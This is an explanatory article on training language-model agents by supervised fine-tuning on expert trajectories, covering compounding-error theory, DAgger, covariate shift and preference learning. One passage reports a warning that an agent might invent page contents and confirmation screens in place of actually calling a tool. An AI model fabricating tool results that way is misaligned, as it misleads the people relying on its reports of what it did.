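# Supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories versus preference learning for language-model agents

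## How are language-model agents trained on expert trajectories?

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that carries out the commands it writes, such as a web search, a click on a page, a call to a programming interface or a shell command. The software returns the result as text, the model writes its next command, and the loop continues until the agent completes or abandons the task. Developers commonly teach a model to work this way through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert trajectories, which are recordings of a person or system that already does the task well. Researchers in robotics and control used the same technique long before language models existed and call it behaviour cloning.

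Since 2024, several research groups have argued that cloned agents explore too little, and that preference learning, a second round of training on pairs of better and worse attempts, fixes this. Whether they are right depends largely on how cloning changes a model and on what "explore" means.

### A task as a sequence of decisions

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a short run from WebShop, a simulated online shop that researchers use to test agents. The agent's task is to find a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars.

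| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search[hair growth treatment 3pc] | a page of search results |
| 2 | click[B09S12LVLZ] | the product's page, with its options |
| 3 | click[3pcs] | a note that the option is now selected |
| 4 | click[buy now] | the run ends with a reward of 1.0 |

The agent's output at each step is an action, and the environment's response is an observation. A trajectory is the full record, including the instruction, and its horizon is the number of steps, four in this example. Expert runs average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), and 14.4 in ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments).

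The reward is a score for the attempt. WebShop computes it at purchase, from how well the product's attributes and price match the request. Song and colleagues also show a cloned agent on the same task. It skipped step 3, bought the item without choosing the option, and got 0.5. ALFWorld gives 1 for a completed chore and 0 for anything else. Many real tools provide no score. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses ToolBench, a collection of 16,464 real web interfaces. A ToolBench run ends when the agent calls a function named Finish, either to give an answer or to give up.

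The state at step $t$ is everything the agent conditions on when it picks its next action:

$$s_t = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $u$ is the instruction, and $a$ and $o$ are actions and observations. At step 3 above, the state holds the request, the search, the results, the first click and the product page, but not the shop's database. Song and colleagues therefore treat the task as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which the agent cannot see the environment's true condition and must rely on its observations.

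A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. Given the observations in a run, the probability that the policy produces all of the run's actions is the product of these terms over the steps. An "action" usually includes the reasoning that the model writes before the command, since it generates the two together.

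### The cloning loss

Take a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of expert trajectories $\tau^*$ and mark everything the expert did or saw with an asterisk. Behaviour cloning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,\tau^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid s_t^*)\right]$$

The training code joins the instruction, actions and observations into one long text. At each token of an expert action, the model assigns a probability to the token that the expert produced. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the expert's tokens more likely, so the largest corrections come where the model gave those tokens the lowest probability.

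The formula conditions on $s_t^*$, the expert's history. Suppose the model would have opened a different product at step 2. The loss penalises that choice, but the model's input at step 3 still contains the page the expert opened. This is called teacher forcing. It is used because nobody recorded the other product's page or what the expert would have done there, so the data contain no target for that situation. It is also convenient because tools don't have to run during training. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), on agents that manipulate images with code, describes SFT that uses the recorded tool outputs as context instead.

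The model reads both actions and observations, but the training code multiplies the observations' share of the loss by zero. *TriPhysBench* (2026), on agents for physics problems, explains that the agent is responsible for choosing the operation and the external program for the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model that learns to predict tool output may start inventing page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool. The loss still falls smoothly when this happens, so it doesn't alert developers to the problem.

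That warning seems too strong. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained the same models with and without observations in the loss, on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% at the first attempt when trained on actions only and 4.4% when trained on both. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 9.2% with actions only and 7.9% with both. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model did better if it had also been trained on observations (7.2% against 5.6%), while the larger one did worse on single attempts but better when given sixteen. Including only actions in the loss looks like a reasonable default but not a necessity. Action-only training also left the models worse at predicting terminal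 output than they had been before fine-tuning.

### Where the demonstrations come from

Some expert trajectories are recorded from people. *OpenCUA* (2025) built a recorder that runs in the background on annotators' own computers and captures the screen, mouse and keyboard, and gave the annotators a list of about 200 applications and websites to work in. Earlier projects required "gold" trajectories, in which every step was correct. *OpenCUA* dropped this requirement, arguing that a model trained only on flawless work has no chance to learn to notice mistakes and recover from them. Human recordings are expensive, and *CUA-Suite* (2026) still describes good ones for specialised desktop software as a bottleneck.

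More often, the expert is a stronger model. ChatGPT produced the trajectories in ToolBench, whose second release has more than 120,000. For WebShop, Song and colleagues supplemented a few human runs with runs by GPT-4 and kept those with a reward above 0.7. The practice has since spread. *TRACE* (2026) begins training a diagnostic agent with 1,200 examples from Claude Opus 4.8, filtered so that the final diagnosis matches the known answer. Claude received hints on hard cases. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using Kimi K2.6 to generate 14,169 video-analysis trajectories with 81,366 actions, keeping only runs with correct answers and working tool calls.

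Scripted solvers are the third source. ScienceWorld comes with search algorithms that compute a correct sequence of steps for each sub-task. These programs don't produce written reasoning, so Song and colleagues had GPT-4 write a rationale for every step afterwards. An agent trained to imitate this data learns to produce rationales that played no part in the solver's choice of actions.

### Why developers start with cloning

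The loss contains no reward, so this training can be used in the many environments that cannot supply one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web form that may appear to go through without any sign of whether each field was right. Training also needs only the recorded trajectories, not a live website or a simulator that resets itself thousands of times.

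This saving applies only to the training run, not to making the data. Recording the trajectories still requires running an environment, and the filters just described act as rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected their own demonstrations for Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, by letting a model try each of 495 training tasks four times and keeping one run that earned full reward. This left 452 tasks, because they excluded any task on which no attempt earned full reward.

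Cloning also provides a denser training signal than reinforcement learning with a single score at the end. That score reflects whether the run as a whole went well, but doesn't identify which of fifteen steps ruined it, whereas cloning supplies a target for every token of every action. This can greatly improve a weak model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that cloning raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 25.0% to 80.5% in ALFWorld, from 6.0% to 35.9% in Tau-Bench and from zero to 47.3% in WebShop. Cloning also makes later reinforcement learning more effective. With reinforcement learning alone, the same model reached 0.8% on WebShop, because it succeeded too rarely to get many rewards to learn from. After cloning, the same procedure took it to 80.5%. Both TRACE and the Nemotron models also use SFT before reinforcement learning.

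### Whose states are in the data

Cloning has these conveniences, but it trains the agent on data from someone else's run. Data are on-policy if they come from states that the agent in training reached by its own actions, and off-policy if another policy reached them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice will rarely reach. Similarly, one early mistake can lead an agent to states missing from the recordings, which therefore don't show it how to recover. Further mistakes are more likely there, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

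Training data are on-policy when the agent being trained reached the states itself, even if an expert labeled them. For example, an agent might wander into an unfamiliar part of a website, and an expert might then write down the right next click. On-policy data become outdated during training because every update changes the policy, so earlier runs came from a slightly different agent.

Preference data can be on-policy or off-policy. A preference pair consists of two attempts at the same task, or two actions at the same point in it, with one marked as better. Training on the pair makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The two WebShop runs above, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, could form such a pair. Song and colleagues have the agent try each training task and pair its run with the expert's when their rewards differ, so one half of each pair is on-policy. Chen and colleagues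 took both halves from ChatGPT's search trees in ToolBench, where ChatGPT had tried a branch, abandoned it and gone back, so their pairs are entirely off-policy.

### What "explore" means in the claim

Later work repeats the claim about exploration in the form these two papers gave it. Chen and colleagues write that cloning "fails to adequately explore the environment" and can therefore end in suboptimal strategies. Song and colleagues write that it "lacks the ability to explore the environment". Both groups start from a clone, continue with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that trains a policy on preference pairs, and report higher scores than with cloning alone. This recipe is now common. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) also uses the clone as the reference policy, the frozen copy with which the trained policy is compared during preference training.

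"Explore" has two meanings here. The first, training-time exploration, means trying actions that the expert did not take, so that their consequences enter the training data. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this exploration comes mainly from random sampling when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model picks tokens at random, which sometimes leads to new actions. In Tau-Bench, for example, the correct function for looking up a customer is find_user_id_by_name_zip. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues let a model propose its own calls, it wrote find_user_id_by_name_and_zip, and the system returned an error saying that no such action existed. A model trained only to imitate expert runs without this mistake would not see what follows it.

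Run-time exploration happens after training, when an agent opens drawers, reads documentation or lists a directory to find information it needs. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures it by putting an agent in an environment without a task and calculating the share of a prepared list of places, objects and possible uses that the agent discovers.

In the 2024 papers, "exploration" sometimes refers to training and sometimes to run-time behaviour. Song and colleagues use "exploration phase" to mean the collection of failed runs for training, yet one of their showcase examples concerns run-time behaviour. Asked to find an animal, the cloned agent looked around the living room twice and settled on a finger painting, while the preference-trained agent went outside, looked around and found a frog egg. Chen and colleagues complain that cloning explores too little, then count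 it as a success that their own agent avoids needless "branch explorations" at run time. These claims don't conflict if the first concerns training and the second concerns run-time search, but Chen and colleagues never make that distinction. In their method, ChatGPT did the exploring before training began, and the trained model did none.

Behavioral cloning involves no exploration during training, because the learner takes no actions while it trains. The same is true of DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. Whether a cloned agent explores at run time is an empirical question, and it may explore well. For example, if the expert checked three cupboards before finding the mug, the clone can learn to check cupboards too. Exploration during training also doesn't guarantee exploration afterwards. Ye and colleagues found that agents trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks still tended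 to stop looking early or cycle through a few familiar states, even though they had tried many actions of their own during training.

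## How do small mistakes compound over a long task?

Developers can measure a clone's error rate by comparing its actions with its expert's in recorded states, but that rate can badly understate how much mistakes hurt performance once the agent acts by itself. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the worst case mentioned above, in which the performance loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Whether language-model agents face this worst case depends on several assumptions, and theorists have revised their view of those assumptions since 2024.

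### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the agent receives a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that the expert is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert at step $t$, in a state the expert reached, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

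Now let the clone act. Until its first mistake it does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that mistake there is no limit on the clone's error rate, since $\varepsilon$ describes only the expert's states. At worst the clone pays the full cost of 1 at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, counting step $t$ itself, where the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over every point at which the first mistake could come gives

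$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the expert. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the number of steps that a slip can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle expression equals $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, or about half the final bound.

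In some tasks, one mistake can make the actions that follow wrong too. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. Each round, the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1. In the first round, the right button is the one in the picture. After that, the right button is 1 if the picture differs from the previous right answer and 0 if it matches. If the pictures are 1, 0, 1, the right answers are 1, 1, 0. Suppose a clone of an expert player has learned the rule but presses 0 by mistake in the first round. It then applies the rule to its own last press and gets 0 and 1, which are both wrong. It will stay wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. The expert never made a mistake, so its recordings contain no example of recovering from one.

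*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar loop in self-driving cars. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so a clone learns to predict each action mostly from the one before. If it brakes once by mistake, it becomes more likely to brake again. Language-model agents also read their own earlier actions at every step, so they could get stuck in the same way.

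### A worked example

Suppose an agent fine-tuned on expert trajectories makes a mistake with probability 0.02 at each step of a 50-step task. The probability that it completes the task without a mistake is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$.

The cost of the slips depends on the environment. If each slip costs only the step on which it happens, the agent loses $50 \times 0.02 = 1$ step on average. If it loses every step from the first slip onwards, then step $t$ is lost whenever there has been a slip by that point, which has probability $1-0.98^t$. The average loss is then

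$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.98^{t}\right) = 50 - 49\left(1-0.98^{50}\right) \approx 18.8$$

| Steps in the task | Probability of no slip | Steps lost if a slip costs one step | Steps lost if a slip spoils the rest | The bound $\varepsilon T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 1 | 18.8 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2 | 57.5 | 200 |

At an error rate of 2%, doubling the length of the task triples the loss in the bad case instead of quadrupling it, because an agent can't lose more steps than the task has. At 0.1%, that limit matters less, and the loss rises almost fourfold, from 1.25 steps to 4.89. The loss in the button game is a little smaller than in the table's bad case, because a second slip repairs the first. The clone would press the wrong button in 14.6 of 50 rounds on average.

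Many agent benchmarks give a single score at the end. A run can then lose at most 1, however many steps go wrong, so the bound becomes $\varepsilon T$ instead of $\varepsilon T^2$. In the example, if any mistake makes the run fail, the agent fails 64% of the time.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, prove an error bound for language models that learn single operations and then have to chain them. The probability of a wrong final answer is at most the error rate on single operations times a coverage factor, which compares how often a situation comes up over all the steps of the long task with how often it came up in training. This factor is at least $T$, the number of steps, and it is larger if the long task contains situations that were rare in training. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on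 single insertions and deletions in arrays, search trees and other data structures. The model often improved at those operations but gained little on sequences of them, whereas training on sequences helped with both. These models learned from reward rather than from expert trajectories, but a model fine-tuned on expert trajectories has the same problem if its long tasks lead to situations that those trajectories rarely cover.

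### DAgger and recoverability

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting data on how to recover from mistakes by letting the learner make them during training. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
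2. Let the current policy act, and save every state that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In step 2 the learner's own action takes effect, and the expert's answer serves only as a label. This is like a learner driving while an instructor in the passenger seat writes down how they would have steered. Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to take control for a random share of the steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise spend its time in states that later policies will never visit.

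Labels of this kind help only if the agent can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action, in any state the agent might reach, can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an agent opens the wrong product in an online shop, an expert might undo the mistake in two or three steps by returning to the search results. If the agent buys the wrong product, nothing the expert does afterwards will help, and $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left. Later papers call a task *recoverable* when $u$ is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task.

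Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of $\varepsilon$, this time in the states that the learner itself reaches. To bound its total cost, imagine a series of runs. In the first, the expert takes every step. In the next, the learner takes step 1 and the expert does the rest, then the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the learner takes them all. Neighbouring runs differ in who takes a single step, with the expert finishing in both cases. This swap matters only if the two disagree at that step, and then it costs at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ swaps gives

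$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With $u = 3$ and the numbers from the example, the learner loses at most 3 steps out of 50, or 6 out of 100. This bound grows linearly with the length of the task, but it becomes quadratic again if $u$ is as large as $T$.

DAgger reaches a bound of this form after a number of rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. The proof uses a result from online learning, which shows that a learner that always retrains on everything it has seen will, on average, do almost as well as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one of DAgger's policies therefore satisfies the bound, up to a constant, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by the error of that best policy on all the states collected.

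This replacement error may be larger than the clone's original error rate. The clone only had to match the expert in states the expert reached, while DAgger's data also include the unusual states that early policies reached. If a model is too weak to predict the expert in those states, its mistakes will still grow linearly, but from a higher error rate. DAgger also needs an expert that can respond in any state, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough. Ross and colleagues used a person as the expert for a kart-racing game and a planning program for *Super Mario Bros.*

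Varied recordings can also sometimes partly limit how mistakes compound. Spencer and colleagues assume that the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. The loss from plain cloning is then at most $TCu\varepsilon$ or $T^2\varepsilon$, whichever is smaller. With $C = 4$ and the numbers above, the loss is at most 12 steps out of 50. Demonstrations that include mistakes and their repair make $C$ smaller, which is a theoretical reason to keep imperfect human recordings, as *OpenCUA* does. For robots, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data show how the expert corrects small deviations.

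Small mistakes can compound faster for robots than for text agents. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities such as forces, an imitating agent's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. In discrete settings such as language, the growth is at worst polynomial.

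### Why cloning can do better than the bound

For more than a decade, the usual summary of this theory was that error grows quadratically with task length $T$ for cloning and linearly for DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this comparison can be misleading. The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound is correct, but it treats $\varepsilon$ as given. In practice, $\varepsilon$ depends on the amount of data and the training loss, and very different clones can have the same $\varepsilon$.

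Two clones can have the same average error rate of 0.02 per step on 50-step tasks but make mistakes in very different shares of their runs. If the first errs independently at each step, 64% of its runs contain a mistake. If the second copies the expert perfectly on 49 tasks out of 50 and disagrees with it at every step on the remaining one, only 2% of its runs contain a mistake, and it loses at most one step per run on average. The quadratic bound holds for both clones but greatly overstates the second one's loss.

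Foster and colleagues therefore measure error over whole runs. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the expert would choose different actions at least once in a run. If the expert is deterministic, $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. So $\rho$ can be estimated from the expert's runs alone, and the shift to unfamiliar states does not increase it. If a run can earn a total reward of at most $R$, the clone falls short of the expert by at most $R\rho$ on average.

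The ordinary cloning loss turns out to be well suited to keeping $\rho$ small. Because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the expert's actions in a run, the policy with the lowest loss is the one that makes the recorded runs as a whole most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

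Here $J$ is the expected total *reward*, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. For a neural network, $\log|\Pi|$ stands in for the model's flexibility. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and a total reward between 0 and 1, the clone's expected reward would be within 0.014 of the expert's with 95% confidence, whether the runs had 5 steps or 500.

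The result assumes that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, which theorists call *realizability*. It also depends on whether the expert is deterministic and whether the learner uses the same parameters at every step. The table gives the bounds from Foster and colleagues without constants and minor logarithmic terms. In it, $d$ is $\log|\Pi|$, and $d_{\max}$ is the same quantity for the most flexible single step.

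| Reward | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate parameters for each step | Stochastic expert, shared parameters, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at most $R$ | $Rd/n$ | $TRd_{\max}/n$ | $R\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| Up to 1 at every step ($R = T$) | $Td/n$ | $T^2d_{\max}/n$ | $T\sqrt{d/n}$ |

For a deterministic expert with shared parameters, the older analysis of cloning gave a bound of $TRd/n$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the maximum total reward. This becomes $T^2d/n$ when every step earns a reward. DAgger's bound is $uTd/n$, where $u$ is the reward lost through one mistake. If no step earns more than 1, $R$ is at most $T$, so DAgger's bound is no better than the newer one for cloning unless a mistake loses less than a single step's reward.

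No algorithm can close the remaining gap on every task. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least a constant times $T/n$. This bound holds even for methods that can query the expert in any state the learner reaches, and even though mistakes in this task are easy to repair.

Foster and colleagues also trained clones on runs of different lengths. The clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with length in a simulated walking task or the Atari game *BeamRider*, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complicated rule for longer strings of brackets. A long task can therefore be hard to clone even if mistakes don't compound, because there is more to learn.

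### What happens when the assumptions fail

A stochastic expert may choose differently each time it meets the same state, so even a perfect copy will often disagree with it. The clone has to learn the expert's probabilities, which takes more data. Halving the performance gap between clone and expert requires four times as many runs instead of twice as many. If every step earns a reward, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with $T^2$ in the worst case. DAgger can't avoid this, because the same worst case applies to methods that query the expert. If the only reward is a single score at the end, the number of runs still doesn't depend on $T$. With rewards at every step, the growth is linear again if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected total reward by more than a constant.

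If each step has its own parameters, the learner must fit $T$ policies, and what it learns at step 3 does not help at step 4. DAgger keeps its traditional advantage in this case, and Foster and colleagues prove that a version of it replaces $R$ with $u$ in the bound. But a language model uses the same weights at every step, so this case has little bearing on agents.

The most serious problem arises when the learner cannot represent the expert. Suppose that even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$ in the expert's states. For cloning that simply counts disagreements, the bound becomes

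$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; RT\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}\right)$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. More recordings shrink the first term in the brackets but not the second. If every step earns a reward, $R = T$ and the second term contributes $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}T^2$. This is Ross and Bagnell's bound again, with an error rate that no amount of data will reduce.

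Spencer and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2021. They call a problem easy if the learner can represent the expert's policy, and hard if it can't and the expert also never visits some of the states the learner reaches. They found that the standard imitation benchmarks were all easy and that plain cloning did very well on them. Results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for or against compounding.

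The logarithmic loss doesn't remove the problem. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far a student's distribution over whole runs is from the teacher's. They show that, even with unlimited data, cloning can select a student whose squared distance from the teacher is about $T$ times that of the best student available. It can do worse still if some policies give zero probability to actions the teacher takes, because one such action in the recordings makes the loss infinite and rules out even an otherwise good policy. Mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the loss fixes this, but the factor of $T$ remains.

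Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits the policy one step at a time can avoid this factor in the worst case. The result applies to some methods that train on the learner's own states. Their example is rather special because the mismatch between teacher and student is exponentially small. An estimator that compares policies on whole runs avoids the factor, but it requires too much computation for large models.

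Querying the expert can still help a limited learner in particular cases. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a bad first action is easy to correct in the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the correction, which takes far fewer runs. Since the task has only two steps, this advantage doesn't come from a long horizon. In another of their examples, the gain comes from deliberate exploration, which a later section covers.

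### A small model copying a large one

A small open model trained on GPT-4's runs in WebShop, the simulated shop from the previous section, is trained with logarithmic loss and uses the same weights at every step. No run earns a reward of more than 1. GPT-4 normally samples its words from a distribution, so the expert is stochastic. This makes learning slower but does not bring back a dependence on $T$.

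The small model is much less likely to be able to represent GPT-4's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of this mismatch. Scripted solvers can cause it too. If a solver reads the simulator's internal state, no student, however large, can work out the solver's choices from the observations alone.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much this matters. They compared SFT with on-policy distillation, a relative of DAgger in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given them. The teacher was a model improved with reinforcement learning, and the student was a copy of the same model before that training, so the student was guaranteed to be able to represent the teacher. On number puzzles and mathematics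 problems, SFT brought the student up to the teacher's level, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

SFT did much worse when the teacher came from outside the student's model family. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that copied DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell well short of its teacher's score of over 95%. The experiments did not include on-policy distillation from DeepSeek, so they do not show whether training on the student's own answers would have fixed this.

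Zhang, Gai and colleagues also prove that a mismatch in ability between teacher and student hurts cloning even when the task has only one step and nothing can compound. A strong teacher may almost never write the kind of answer that a small student could learn to write, so its recordings hold very little information about which of those answers are good. The student can get that information by writing answers for the teacher to score, as long as the teacher's scores agree with the reward on every answer the student could produce. So when a small agent falls short of a large expert on a long task, compounding is one possible explanation and a difference in ability is another. Telling them apart would require checking whether the agent does worse in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

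Apart from He and colleagues' bound on wrong answers, all the bounds so far measure the gap between the learner and its expert. If the expert completes 60% of its tasks, even a gap of zero guarantees only that the clone will complete 60%. The same is true of DAgger, whose labels come from the same expert. A clone may do better than its expert in practice, but these theorems don't imply that it will. Developers can give the clone a somewhat better standard to match by keeping only the expert's successful runs, as Song and colleagues did for WebShop.

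Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, come closest to an exception. They treat the teacher as a good policy that takes a corrupted action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and study what a student needs to match the good policy instead of the noisy teacher. A run of $T$ steps is free of corruption with probability $(1-\eta)^T$, so clean examples of long tasks are rare. If the student learns only from recordings of the teacher, the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. At $\eta = 0.1$ this factor is about 240 for 50 steps and 46,000 for 100. If the student acts and the noisy teacher labels the states it reaches, the number grows only with $T^2$. Both results assume that the learner knows the noise, although they extend the second result to unknown noise when the good policy is deterministic.

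On-policy distillation often beats SFT even when teacher and student have the same architecture, so an architecture mismatch can't explain the advantage. Zhang, Gai and colleagues, however, found no such advantage. The amount of noise in the teacher may explain the difference. Sriraman and colleagues tested a version of on-policy distillation on GSM8K and on sums of 31 numbers, and it performed about as well as cloning when the teacher was clean. When they corrupted a fifth of the teacher's actions in the sums, or made its choice of words much more random on GSM8K, distillation did far better than cloning.

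## Do language-model agents drift from their experts, and can the expert correct them?

*Covariate shift* is the mismatch between the states in a clone's training data and the states it reaches by itself, and two groups have measured it in coding agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues compared the histories of cloned agents with those of their expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), Li, Qiang and colleagues measured how much a student and its expert disagree in the states that the student reaches. Both groups also let the expert step in while the student was working and, without using preference pairs, produced better agents than cloning alone did.

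### How far students drift

A coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of the code. It searches the files, edits them, runs tests and submits a patch, all of which can take up to 80 turns. Lauffer and colleagues measured drift in two Qwen2.5-Coder students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned by cloning Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked ten bugs at random and sampled 50 runs from each model. They then used a separate embedding model to turn the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories get similar numbers.

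At each turn, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to groups of ten histories and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert. Its usual form is

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_E \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the histories from the student ($S$) or expert ($E$). The distance is large if the average histories are far apart or if the runs vary in different ways.

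The distance dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. Runs naturally become more varied as they get longer, so Lauffer and colleagues also compared groups of the expert's runs with each other. The distance between those groups stayed very low throughout, so natural variety doesn't explain the growth.

However, the measure counts any difference from the expert, harmful or not. A student that fixes a bug in its own way also drifts from the expert's histories. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* reports that the two students drifted by about the same amount. Yet the larger one fixes more than twice as many bugs on the standard benchmark, so the amount of drift alone is a poor guide to how often an agent fails.

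The measure that Li, Qiang and colleagues used is closer to the theory of compounding errors, because it compares what the two models would write next in the same state. It is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the student's own runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid c)}{\pi_E(x \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $c$ is all the text before the next token $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_E$ is the expert. The divergence is zero when the student and expert always assign the same probabilities. At 0.10, the student assigns its own tokens about 1.1 times the probability the expert does, and at 0.27 about 1.3 times.

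Li, Qiang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter student attempt 100 bugs at various stages of SFT. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to about 0.126. These figures compare stages of training, so they don't show whether disagreement grows from turn to turn within a run. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute the later rise to covariate shift, but overfitting could also explain it, because the SFT data consisted of only 684 successful runs. Measuring the divergence in the expert's states as well would help distinguish these explanations. For students trained on runs that mixed student and expert turns, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

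### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Drift does little harm if an agent works just as well in unfamiliar states. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of one kind of unfamiliar state, a history that contains the model's own errors. They gave language models a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

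All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%.

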